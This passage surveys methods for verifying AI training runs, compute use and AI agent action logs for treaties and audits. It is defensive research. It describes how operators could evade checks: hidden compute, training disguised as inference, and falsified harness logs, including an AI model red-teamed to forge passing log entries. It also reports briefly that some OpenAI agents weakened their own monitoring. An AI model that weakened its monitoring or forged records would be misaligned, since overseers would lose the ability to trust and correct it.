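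A GPU splits sums with thousands of terms among many small processors. Different GPU models split them differently, and even on one chip, the order of addition can depend on which processor finishes first. The order affects rounding, and the rounding differences carry through the weights into later steps, so two honest runs of the same training diverge. The verifier has to allow some difference to avoid accusing honest operators, but a loose tolerance leaves room for real changes. Longer segments give the runs more time to diverge, although they save storage because the operator keeps fewer checkpoints.

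An operator can instead force its chips to add in a fixed order. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) reports an overhead of 1.6 to 8.2 percent for a Llama model with 7 billion parameters on eight H100 GPUs. Some ways of dividing a larger model among GPUs are much harder to make exactly reproducible. For one of them, the existing settings for doing so cut communication speed between the GPUs by 64 to 89 percent.

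### OVIG

Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, accept that re-runs differ and try to measure how much they should. Their system is for a customer that pays an outside operator to adapt an existing model:

1. The customer publishes the starting model, the dataset, the settings and the tolerance.
2. The operator trains the model and saves its state at regular intervals. It then posts Merkle roots of the saved states and the final model to a blockchain.
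3. The posted roots, together with a random value that appears later, determine which intervals to check.
4. Every member of a committee re-runs those intervals. If any of them fails, the operator loses its fee and some or all of a deposit.

Neighbouring intervals share a saved state, so the operator cannot submit honest pieces that do not fit together.

OVIG compares gradients instead of weights. The committee calculates one gradient from its own result and another from the operator's saved state, using the same batch. Su and colleagues chose gradients because some training settings shrink a deviation's effect on the weights. They also compare the full distribution of differences, from smallest to largest, so that averaging does not hide a large error in a few places. To set the tolerance, they ran honest training on ten types of GPU, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD, and recorded the differences.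 They tripled this tolerance for the attack tests.

The experiments used two language models (Qwen3-4B and BERT-large), an image classifier and an image generator. Most covered only part of the model, such as 24.9 million of Qwen's 4 billion parameters. In each experiment, the operator cheated in 200 of 1,000 intervals by leaving out a tenth of the batch, reusing an old gradient, calculating with less precision or altering the data. OVIG rejected all 200 of these intervals and none of the 800 honest ones. When the team reused a tolerance with a different dataset, OVIG wrongly rejected at most 1.1 percent of honest intervals.

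In a harder test, the operator knew the tolerance and tried to change particular answers without exceeding it. The operator changed 86 percent of the chosen answers in Qwen with no check in place, and none under OVIG. A limit on the distance between weights, as in proof-of-learning, also stopped every attempt when each interval was one step long, but stopped none when intervals were 2,000 steps long.

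Su and colleagues modelled a run of a million steps with a saved state every 2,000. A committee of five re-ran 5 percent of the intervals, which added 14.3 percent to the computing. The operator had to store 46 GiB, compared with about 91 TiB if it had saved every step. These figures are for training the 24.9-million-parameter part of Qwen, so they are a poor guide to the computing and storage needed for a whole frontier model.

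The perfect detection rate applies only to intervals that the committee opens. In this example it opens 25 out of 500, so an operator that falsifies one interval has a 95 percent chance of escaping detection. OVIG relies on the deposit, about $493 here, to make falsification unprofitable. This is a reasonable deterrent for a contractor who might cheat to save money. It would not deter a government or a developer hiding a dangerous capability, so a compliance scheme would need to open many more intervals.

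### Checking updates during the run

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) describe a system they built that does the checking on the operator's own machines. A recording program runs alongside the training software and adds an entry to a signed hash chain for every update. Each entry contains hashes of the batch and short fingerprints of the weights before and after the update. The program also repeats a random 1 percent of the updates as the run proceeds, so an operator that makes 300 false updates has about a 95 percent chance of having at least one repeated, by the same arithmetic as before.

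Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. In the 2-billion-parameter run, it made training take up to 19% longer and use up to 11% more memory. The system almost always detected added, removed or substituted text when the amount was at least what earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. A verifier can also use the record to check whether a particular text was in the training data, for instance whether a developer trained on the questions of a test.

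The operator can keep its training method private, but it also controls the computer that runs the recording program. Liu and Sharma disguise the program's code and assume that the operator cannot copy, imitate or alter it. They describe this as an engineering compromise for speed. This protection may be enough for a research leaderboard like the one they released, but a treaty partner would be unwise to rely on it.

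### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof of training could show that the operator followed the declared procedure without revealing the weights or data. It is much harder to produce than a proof of one reply, because it must also cover the gradient and update calculations at each training step, and a run has many thousands of steps. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites about 15 minutes per step for Kaizen, a 2024 system, on an image-recognition network called VGG-11. At that speed, proving 18,000 steps would take about 188 days. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate that earlier methods would make frontier training about 500,000 times as expensive.

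Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model, is easier to prove. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls it the natural starting point, because the operator can train a small add-on and leave the original weights unchanged. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, a system called VeriLoRA can prove one fine-tuning step on a model with 13 billion parameters in about 250 seconds. Training can also be proved for simpler kinds of model. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) presents the first proof of training for XGBoost, a widely used method that builds decision trees from tables of data.

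A proof of training can also help auditors answer later questions. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which the operator first proves that a committed dataset produced the committed weights. Auditors can then request the result of a calculation on the hidden dataset and weights.

Liang and colleagues avoid most of the computation by leaving the training steps out of the proof. In zkLLMPoT, the operator commits to its finished weights, the auditor then chooses some texts, and the operator proves the model's loss on them. The main operations took 41 to 59 seconds to prove for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one of 13 billion. Despite the name, this is closer to a proof of evaluation than of training. A very low loss on a text may suggest that the model saw it in training, but the proof does not establish which data or procedure produced the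 weights.

### Combining proofs with random checks

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving only randomly chosen parts of a training run. The operator commits to the training procedure, dataset and initial weights in advance. During the run, it posts Merkle roots of intermediate results, while separate devices on the network cables hash the data the machines send to one another. These devices give the verifier some evidence that the operator did not invent the calculations.

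When an auditor picks a step, the operator repeats it in private and produces a zero-knowledge proof that the results match both sets of hashes. The proof covers a random selection of numbers from each large calculation. Checking 4,605 numbers leaves a chance of less than one in 10²⁰ (0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵) of missing an error that affects at least 1 percent of the results. The proofs can also include a running total of the computing used, so the operator cannot produce valid proofs for a run that exceeds its declared limit.

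The team estimates that the system would add 2 to 10 percent to the operator's costs for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, and expects a deployable proof of concept to take about three years. The system is still a design, with 13 open problems. The riskiest is the proof of the gradient calculation, which the team says nobody has demonstrated for a model with even a million parameters. This presumably refers to proofs in the exact arithmetic that GPUs use, since the same paper describes earlier systems that handled larger models in simplified arithmetic. The design also leaves out reinforcement learning and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token.

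### Who gets to see the secrets

Re-running a segment requires the weights, the data and the code, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets.

| Who repeats the work | Who else sees the material | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| An auditor, as in proof-of-training-data | The auditor | The auditor keeps the secrets and has suitable chips |
| A committee, as in OVIG | The committee, and anyone else who wants the public dataset | Most of the members are honest |
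| A program on the operator's machines, as in Training Witnesses | Nobody needs to see the training method | The operator cannot tamper with the program |
| The operator, with a zero-knowledge proof | Nobody | Somebody makes the proofs work at this scale |
| An isolated data centre that both sides trust | Nobody outside it | Both sides accept the building and its equipment |

Small random checks can together expose a large share of the training data. For proof-of-learning, Jia and colleagues calculate that a verifier who repeats a fraction c of every epoch will see, on average, 1 − (1 − c)ᴱ of the dataset over E epochs. A verifier who checks 5 percent of each epoch will see about 40 percent of the dataset after ten epochs.

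An auditor may also lack the hardware to rerun even one segment of a very large training run. Choi and colleagues suggest that the operator could then rerun the segment on its own machines and save checkpoints closer together. The auditor would choose among the shorter segments, and the two sides would repeat the process until a segment was small enough for the auditor to rerun.

For rivals who share no auditor, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* prefers re-runs in facilities with no outside network connection, and keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback in case they mature. TEEs already protect models during evaluations, but *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, considers current versions generally impractical for training the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

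### What a valid transcript leaves out

A transcript that passes every check is good evidence that the declared data and procedure produced a particular set of weights. It does not show where the data came from, so the dataset could include text written by an undeclared model. If training began from an existing model instead of random weights, the verifier also needs a proof of how that model was trained. Jia and colleagues require a chain of proofs that goes back to random weights.

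The operator could also train a second model on other chips and post nothing about it. The transcript of the first run would still be accurate, and drawing more segments would not reveal the second run, because the verifier can only draw from segments that the operator declared. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, therefore proposes checking a data centre's workloads to establish that none of them is frontier training.

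## Accounting for all the computing in a data centre

A verifier has to know what all the chips were doing to rule out a hidden second run, but each attestation covers only one virtual machine. Gloria Z points out that confidential virtual machines on the same chip cannot inspect one another, so the isolation that protects customers' data also stops the attested software from detecting a second workload.

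Rules on AI training often measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations, such as additions or multiplications, on numbers with decimal places. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A US executive order required developers to report training above 10²⁶ FLOP until a later order revoked it in January 2025. Both relied on developers' own figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the US and the UK all lacked an independent technical way to check such figures.

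### A hidden 1 percent

Gloria Z gives a rough example of how little spare capacity a violation would need. It comes from an essay for a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has drafted a treaty to prevent the premature creation of superintelligent AI. The draft has a strict threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. Suppose an operator has 10,000 GPUs, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and leaves 1 percent of that capacity out of its declarations:

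1% × 10,000 × 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁷ FLOP per second

10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days

Gloria Z rounds this to 100 days. The calculation assumes that the GPUs always run at full speed. At 40 percent of full speed, the run would take about 290 days.

The choice of threshold matters more. Even at full speed, the same hidden 1 percent would need more than three years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. To rule out a 10²⁴ FLOP run over a full year, the verifier would have to account for about 99.7 percent of this data centre's capacity, compared with about 97 percent for a 10²⁵ FLOP run.

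### Three tests of a declaration

Compute accounting starts with workload declarations, the operator's own statements of what its chips did. A declaration might state that a certain server used model M on data X at a certain time and produced output Y, with hashes in place of the model and the data. Gloria Z sets three tests for these declarations:

- Accuracy: the chips did the declared work, with the declared model and the declared amount of computing.
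- Adherence to policy: the rules allowed that work, for example because it used an approved model with the required safeguards.
- Completeness: the declarations leave out no more than a small, known amount of computing.

An inaccurate declaration can also make an incomplete account look complete. If an operator declares that a job needed 1,000 GPUs when 900 would have been enough, all 1,000 are accounted for on paper, but 100 are free for undeclared work.

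*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides completeness into two problems. An operator could do undeclared work in a data centre the verifier knows about, or use chips the verifier does not know about. A cheating operator would choose the easier option, so the scheme is only about as strong as its weakest check.

### How the account balances

In compute accounting, the verifier compares the work it has confirmed with the work the chips could have done. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe the main parts:

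1. Inspectors count the chips in each data centre, check their identifiers and install cameras to make sure that none leave.
2. The operator keeps a register of everything the chips do. For a training run, this includes the full training transcript.
3. The verifier selects some of the declared workloads and re-runs parts of them.
4. Other checks rule out forbidden work on some of the remaining chips.
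5. The operator argues that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a violation.

Cloud companies already hold much of the data for a simpler version. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula for each customer's use:

compute = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of accelerators

Accelerators are GPUs and similar chips, and utilisation is the fraction of their peak speed that they reach. A customer that used 1,000 of the GPUs in Gloria Z's example at 40 percent utilisation for 30 days would perform about 10²⁴ FLOP. The provider adds up each customer's jobs and compares the total with the accelerator-hours on the bill.

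A customer can get around this by spreading its work across several providers, unless the providers share information. Ansari cites an analysis of the language model BLOOM by the research organisation RAND. BLOOM took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train, which its developers could in theory have split into 58 jobs of 10²² FLOP each. Bills also don't help when a developer owns its data centre, because no outside customer has a reason to dispute them.

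Step 3 would expose the operator's model and code, so rival states would need a mutually trusted data centre. In Baker and colleagues' design, the verifier supplies, secures and operates the computers so that the operator can't falsify the results. The operator controls the outer room, the external connections and the exits to stop the verifier's staff from taking the model away. The room may need shielding to block radio signals. The operator also limits how much information leaves the building, so the verifier might learn only whether a workload passed.

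Re-running a workload confirms its result but not how much computing it originally took. Scher and Thiergart note that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so they perform more operations than the job requires. An operator could overstate this repetition and use the difference in computing for something else. To prevent this, the verifier needs to know how fast the job could have run on those chips, and Baker and colleagues list estimating this as an open research problem.

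### Limiting the connections between chips

Scher and Thiergart's preferred near-term check avoids this problem by limiting what the chips can do. The operator divides them into pods of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each pod and slow ones to everything outside. Text requests and replies are small enough to pass through the slow connections, but the gradients that pods would have to exchange to train a large model together are too large. Inspectors could check the network equipment without seeing any code.

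The check is less useful for a low threshold. One pod of 128 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 90 days without exchanging data with other pods. Slow connections may also become less of an obstacle. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, and that one such run synchronised its computers only once every 38 minutes. Strict limits would also interfere with permitted services that send images or video.

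Scher and Thiergart gave rough estimates of how feasible each method was and how long it would take to develop:

| Method | Feasibility | Development time |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chip owners and locations | High | Under 1 year |
| Inspectors count and identify chips | High | Under 1 year |
| Register of training transcripts | High | Under 1 year |
| Limits on connections between pods | High | Under 1 year |
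| Recorded signatures of approved workloads | High | Under 2 years |
| Partial re-running in a trusted data centre | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Secure processors that monitor AI chips | Medium | 2–5 years |

The quickest methods mostly require physical access and political agreement. The two slowest would reveal more about what the chips did, but they depend on equipment that both sides trust.

### Measuring power

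Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, so that a failure in one would not defeat the others. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that copy samples of network traffic, and sensors that measure physical signals such as power. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work. The sensors appeal to verifiers because the operator does not control them and they could be added to existing data centres.

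However, a power meter alone gives little information about how much computing took place. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested this on NVIDIA A100 GPUs and found that the energy for one operation ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the number format and partly on the values. The same meter reading can therefore come from a small number of operations that each use a lot of energy or a large number that each use little.

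They calculated the most hidden work that a meter could fail to exclude, as a share of the machine's capacity. If the verifier knows that the declared work used a common 16-bit format, the energy limit is

h × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26

Here h is the share of capacity that the declared work takes up. Declared work uses between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation, and hidden work uses at least 0.51. The final 0.26 reflects uncertainty about how much power the chip uses for things other than computing. Hidden work also has to fit into the time that declared work leaves free, so the worst case is h = 0.42, where hidden work could reach 1.16 times the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work in a simpler number format could run twice as fast.

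The figure of 1.16 is an upper limit, and no real schedule may reach it. In a test, the team hid work equal to 0.41 of the machine's capacity without exceeding the energy limit. The upper limit falls as the verifier learns or assumes more, with each row below adding to the one before:

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Hidden work the meter cannot exclude |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 116% of capacity |
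| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it under known conditions | 34% |
| Any hidden work resembles one of two language-model workloads that the team measured | 7.1% |
| The chip was already warmed up and in use | 5.9% |

Even the last figure is almost six times the hidden 1 percent in Gloria Z's example. The second row also requires the verifier to know the chip's clock speed, and Kimpson and colleagues say that no method of checking that speed is ready to deploy. If the verifier doesn't know the speed, re-running the work leaves the limit at about 100 percent. They tested individual GPUs and have not extended the calculation to a whole data centre.

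### Recognising the type of work

Power measurements are better at showing what kind of work a chip is doing. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) separated training from inference (running a finished model) and from non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on an NVIDIA H200. The researchers then disguised training as inference in four ways and tested each disguise on a detector that had learned only from the others. It caught at least 99 percent of the training under three of the four disguises. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) instead uses the GPU's built-in counters, which does not slow the GPU, but the operator controls the chip they are on.

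*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a method that needs no examples of forbidden work. The verifier records the electric current while the GPU does its declared work, then looks for anything different. After learning from recordings of a GPU that was idle or running a small language model, the software flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second periods that contained hidden training. When monitoring continuously, it detected all 188 episodes of training that the operator had mixed in with declared work, typically within three seconds.

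The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 monitored GPUs would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, though a single alarm is a weak basis for a forecast. The more serious weakness is that if the operator secretly trains a model while the verifier records the declared work, the monitor can later miss hidden training without raising any alarm. Inspectors would have to examine the code during the recording, as Scher and Thiergart recommend. Kimpson used one GPU and a model with only 168 million parameters, and did not test an operator that adapted its disguise to the detector.

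As a separate check, Baker and colleagues propose logging random samples of the data that chips exchange and comparing them with the declared workloads. Covering all the traffic would require changes to the equipment that connects the chips, and nobody has a complete method for proving from such logs that a cluster did only its declared work. Gloria Z describes another check, in which the verifier asks for a quick calculation on the declared model's weights. A GPU that had swapped out that model could not reload it in time to answer.

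Baker and colleagues expect that operators could get around the technical layers until much more research is done. Their scheme is also meant to catch the use of thousands of AI chips for several months, which is an easier target than the one in MIRI's draft treaty. The run in Gloria Z's example uses the equivalent of 100 chips.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A more precise method is to count the operations at the chip. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose sealing each AI chip, or a group of chips, in an enclosure with a second processor, called a guarantee processor. All data and instructions to and from the AI chip pass through this processor. If someone tries to open the enclosure, it erases the processor's secret keys and can also permanently disable the AI chip.

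The guarantee processor issues a signed receipt for each piece of work, stating what data went in, what came out and how many FLOP it took. Other guarantee processors can combine these receipts. Suppose three groups of chips contribute to one model:

3 × 10²³ + 4 × 10²³ + 2 × 10²³ = 9 × 10²³ FLOP

The processors can then sign the statement "this model took less than 10²⁴ FLOP" without showing the verifier the exact total or the separate receipts.

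To show that no run exceeded the threshold, the operator needs receipts covering all of its chips' time, including idle time. The processors check that none of the work contributed to a forbidden run and that the receipts add up to the data centre's full capacity. An undeclared job would leave a gap in the total.

The count has to follow each result through later calculations without counting the same work twice. Petrie and colleagues also point out that an operator could bring in the results of earlier computing disguised as ordinary training data. They consider this problem solvable but not yet solved.

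The guarantee processor could also enforce a rule, for instance by stopping a training run once it reaches a certain number of FLOP. States might refuse to give anyone that power over their chips, so Petrie and colleagues also describe a version that only verifies claims.

Nobody had built a complete system when Ansari reviewed the field in April 2026, but some of the parts existed. OpenTitan and Caliptra are open-source designs for security chips that could form the basis of the guarantee processor. NVIDIA's H100 already has counters that record FLOP, but they are meant for debugging and do not resist tampering.

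Scher and Thiergart thought a version for existing chips could be ready for use in under two years. For meters built into new chips, Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to become widespread, a total of at least five and a half years.

### How ready the methods are

Ansari rated 20 ways of using hardware to govern AI. Six of them are for verification:

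| Verification method | Rating |
|---|---|
| Attesting workloads in a TEE | Requires research and development |
| Proof-of-learning and similar proofs of training | Requires research and development |
| Claims from guarantee processors | Requires research and development |
| Remote attestation through licences that a regulator renews | Near-term with commercial TEEs; requires research and development to resist a state |
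| Several parties must sign before a training run can start | Speculative |
| Physical inspection | Currently deployable |

"Near-term" methods need engineering but no fundamental research. Methods rated as requiring research and development have no working prototype, and "speculative" methods are ideas without a clear way to build them. The ratings come from published studies, not new tests, and Ansari chose the more cautious rating when sources disagreed.

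The rating for TEEs is based partly on an older source, which said they could not yet protect work spread across several GPUs. NVIDIA's Blackwell generation has since removed part of that limit, but better hardware does not solve the completeness problem.

Inspection is the only method in the table that a treaty could use immediately, but it cannot provide continuous monitoring. Ansari also rates cloud billing records and basic power monitoring as currently deployable. Together, these could reveal a large undeclared cluster, but they would not easily reveal a small amount of extra work on declared chips.

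### Chips that nobody registered

All of these methods start from a list of known chips, so they cannot reveal a run on chips that are missing from it.

Under MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), chip makers, distributors and server companies would hand over their sales records for the past few years, and national authorities would compare them with the declared clusters to find such chips. This is more practical for AI chips than for most goods because so few factories can make them. Ansari cites a count of fewer than two dozen factories for advanced chips in 2023.

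The records would have to be extremely accurate to rule out small clusters. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA shipped nearly 4 million data-centre GPUs in 2023. If the authorities lost track of 0.1 percent of them, about 4,000 GPUs would be missing, 40 times as many as in Gloria Z's example. Chips that owners had resold or exported before the treaty would be especially hard to trace.

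Inspectors could track random samples of future chips from the factory until their owners destroy them. Chips could also prove their rough location by answering signals from servers in known places. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a quick answer shows that the chip is nearby. Ansari cites an estimate that the servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. But someone who extracted a chip's secret key could answer from another place, and the method cannot locate older chips that are unable to answer the signals.

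The draft treaty also relies on satellite and aerial images, since large data centres have distinctive cooling equipment and need a lot of power. It suggests inspecting aluminium smelters, which already have large power supplies, to check that nobody has turned them into secret data centres. Scher and Thiergart, however, say that satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others, and that searching for hidden buildings might work for sites with more than 50,000 AI chips but is less reliable than tracking the chips. A group of 100 GPUs would fit in 13 ordinary eight-GPU servers, which a satellite could not detect inside a larger building.

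People who work on a secret project could reveal it however well the operator hides the chips. Whistleblower programmes need little new technology, so states could start them long before guarantee processors are available. Baker and colleagues caution that the programmes' success would depend on how many people knew about the violation and how loyal they were. A small project would need fewer people, so it would also be harder to discover this way.

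A verifier would therefore have to decide how to respond to gaps it cannot explain. A missing shipment might be a clerical error, and unexplained power use might come from an inefficient program. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier first ask for an explanation and then investigate the specific data centre or shipment. If doubts remain, it could demand closer inspections, a temporary shutdown of the chips or partial penalties.

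## Recording what AI agents do

An AI agent can break a rule with almost no computing, for example by emailing a confidential file to a journalist. Compute accounting would not reveal this, so the verifier needs a record of the email itself. In most systems, the software that runs the agent, called a harness, writes that record. The harness also passes messages to the model and runs the tools the model calls.

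*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines what records must contain for anyone to check a claim against them. The main example is an invented firm whose agent summarises documents from one folder and emails them. The firm claims that "a person approves every external email".

### From a promise to a claim that someone can check

Nobody could check the firm's statement as it stands, because it does not specify a period, a set of records or what counts as approval. Zhao and colleagues call a claim auditable if it fixes four things in advance:

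- the policy and its version,
- the actions and the period that the claim covers,
- the records that would settle it, who writes each one, and that an auditor can obtain them,
- the rule for reaching a verdict.

The claim "Our agent is safe" fails this test whatever the logs contain. It passes if the firm changes it to "every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7". Under P-7, a signed-in person must approve a permission before the agent sends the email, and the permission must name the recipient and the hash of the attachment. The new claim is narrower. It leaves out emails without attachments and allows one approval to cover several documents for the same recipient.

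To check it, the auditor needs information from several writers:

| What the records must hold | In the example | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| The action and its arguments | "Send email", with the recipient and the attachment's hash | The agent's software |
| The permission | An approval for that recipient and attachment | A separate authorisation server |
| The policy version | P-7, version 3 | The firm |
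| The result | Delivery to that recipient, with a hash of what arrived at the gateway | The mail gateway |
| An identifier for matching entries | tx-19 | The agent's software |

An action's arguments are easy to overlook, but they can determine whether the action is allowed. An agent may be permitted to email some recipients but not others, so a log that records only the type of action cannot show whether the agent complied. Zhao and colleagues note that AIMS, a draft IETF standard for agent identity, has this weakness. Its seven minimum audit fields include the requested action but not arguments such as the recipient.

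### The March emails

The auditor can reach three verdicts. The claim is contradicted if the records show that at least one email violated the policy. It is supported if the records show that the auditor has seen every email in scope and that each one complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

The auditor starts with the agent's settings, which allow it to email any address and include an approval step. The settings show what the agent could do but don't record what it sent in March, so the auditor cannot tell from them whether the claim is true.

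Email tx-19 went out on 4 March. The authorisation server logged a user's approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway logged the delivery at 10:02:15. The recipient and the attachment's hash match in all three logs, so this email complied. The claim about the whole month holds only if every other email matches in the same way.

Email tx-23 went to a press address two days later. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat window, under the user's account, but the authorisation server has no record of permission for the email. If the server's log is complete for the period when someone could have approved the email, then sending it violated P-7 and the claim is contradicted. The user may well have meant to send it, but the verdict concerns only whether the approval met the policy.

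The agent's log contains no permission for email tx-31, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. Someone may have approved the email during that hour, so it would be wrong to report a violation, and the verdict is undecidable. The lost log is a separate finding about the firm's record-keeping.

The auditor then finds that the gateway delivered four emails with attachments from the agent's account, while the agent's log contains only three. The log is signed and hash-chained, and it passes every check. The agent may have sent the fourth email through an unlogged route, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The fourth email is also undecidable until another record identifies the sender.

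The claim about March is therefore contradicted, because of tx-23 alone. Without tx-23 it would still lack support.

### Integrity without completeness

The fourth email shows the difference between integrity and completeness. A log has integrity if nobody has altered its entries, and it is complete if it contains everything that it should. Signatures and hash chains protect only integrity, and Zhao and colleagues prove that adding more of them cannot help with completeness. Consider two possible histories:

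- History 1: the agent sends emails a and b, both with permission.
- History 2: the agent sends a, b and c, and c has no permission. Its software leaves c out of the log.

The log contains a and b in both histories. The final hash in the chain,

H(b ‖ H(a)),

is therefore the same, as is any signature on it. If the operator anchors the log on a public blockchain, the anchored value is the same as well. An auditor who reads only this log has to give the same verdict in both cases. "Supported" would be wrong in History 2 and "contradicted" would be wrong in History 1, so "undecidable" is the only verdict that is never wrong.

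The argument holds whenever a forbidden action could occur without changing any record outside the audited party's control. It assumes that outside records are accurate and that the audited party may omit actions but does not invent them. An auditor can disprove a compliance claim with one violating email and a complete permission log, but needs outside records that would have shown any violation to support one. An operator's own log cannot provide that evidence, even if signed.

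### Twenty-eight false logs

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested whether a hash chain can detect false entries made by the harness, the program that writes the log. They added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding assistant, and made the harness falsify the log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The hash chain still verified in all 28 runs, but a ledger kept outside the harness exposed the falsification each time.

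The hash chain was bound to fail this test because it protects whatever the harness writes. The team's review of 16 agent frameworks is more informative about logs in practice. One AI model read the source code, and a second checked the verdicts. Thirteen frameworks kept no record of the kind the team was looking for, and the other three kept just an append-only log written by the framework itself.

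They also found unintended omissions. The coding agent SWE-agent accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends three in one reply, the harness rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but logs neither the reply nor the rejection. Rejected replies were missing from the logs of 19 of the 28 SWE-agent runs with one model. Those logs looked complete, and every entry in them was true. Among 365 logs that the team had not altered, 33 would have misled a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a gap is deliberate.

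Reading the log more carefully is a poor substitute for a second record. The team made one careful change to each of 115 logs and asked AI models and people which logs someone had altered:

| Reader | Altered logs flagged | Unaltered logs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most changes, but only by flagging two in five honest logs as well.

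### Comparing two records

The outside ledger in this experiment records two things a harness cannot avoid: its messages to and from the model, and its actions on the computer, such as starting programs and changing files. Software then compares the ledger with the harness's own log to find items the log omits and log entries that were invented or altered, which have no match in the ledger.

Dai and colleagues tested the software on 84 new runs, using comparison rules they had fixed in advance, and it found 64 of the 66 changes they had made to the logs. The check for invented entries raised no false alarms. The check for omissions correctly flagged 15 unaltered logs, because SWE-agent had dropped tool calls from them. In an earlier test with five log formats, the software found 109 of 115 changes, but it also flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered logs under the exceptions the team had named beforehand.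 The 37 fell to one after the team extended the list of exceptions. They had seen the logs by then, so the result from the 84 new runs is more reliable.

The team also let an AI model study the rules and try to add false entries that would pass. Of its 100 attempts, 35 got through, all through the same gap. A revised check closed that gap and caught all 50 attempts in the second round.

A harness can also give the model and the log the same false information. In 11 runs, the harness reported a failed software test to the model as passed, so the false result also entered the ledger's copy of the messages. The ledger's other half revealed the discrepancy each time because it had recorded the error code the test program ended with. The last tool output of a run never goes back to the model, so the ledger has only the error code for that output and can miss changes to its text.

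The main assumption is that the operator keeps the ledger honestly. The experiment treats the harness as the possible source of deception, but in a compliance dispute the company that runs both the harness and the ledger may be under suspicion. The model provider's records can help check the ledger. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 runs, and every one matched the ledger exactly. A company that uses another company's model could give a regulator access to such copies, but an AI developer that runs agents on its own model has no separate provider to supply them.

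The tasks in these experiments lasted at most seven minutes, and the team tested only five harnesses. Agents that work for days will produce much larger logs, but the ledger needs to be only about 8 percent larger than the logs it checks.

OpenAI reported in 2026 that some of its agents had weakened their own monitoring, so an agent should not have access to the second record either.

### A gateway that every action must pass

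In the email example, the second record comes from the mail gateway. A gateway can also enforce rules. Amazon's AgentCore, a service for running agents, applies the customer's policies at a gateway before any tool runs, according to AWS's *Prove it part 2*. Zhao and colleagues recommend that the firm's gateway check for a permission before it delivers an email, which would have kept email tx-23 from leaving the firm.

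The gateway's log is complete only if the agent can't act except through the gateway. An agent with a second route to the internet could send files without creating an entry, and proving that no such route exists is a separate task. The gateway may also identify an account but not its user, which is why the fourth email remained undecidable.

Zhao and colleagues count the gateway as independent because a different team at the firm runs it. This is reasonable for an internal audit of the team behind the agent. But a regulator who distrusts the whole firm would need an outsider to run the gateway, or another record that the firm does not control.

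### Permissions from a separate server

The example also needs a record of who approved each email. An agent that keeps this record itself could log an approval that nobody gave. Zhao and colleagues therefore rely on an authorisation server, which keeps its own log and issues a signed permission after a user approves it. The AIMS draft likewise states that confirmations in an agent's interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization".

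A permission is useful to the auditor only if it covers the arguments. If the server approves "send email" without naming the recipient, the approval does not show that anyone agreed to send the file to the press. Even a precise permission does not show that the person understood what they were approving. Someone who must approve hundreds of emails one by one may stop reading them, so Zhao and colleagues prefer a single approval for a clearly defined batch.

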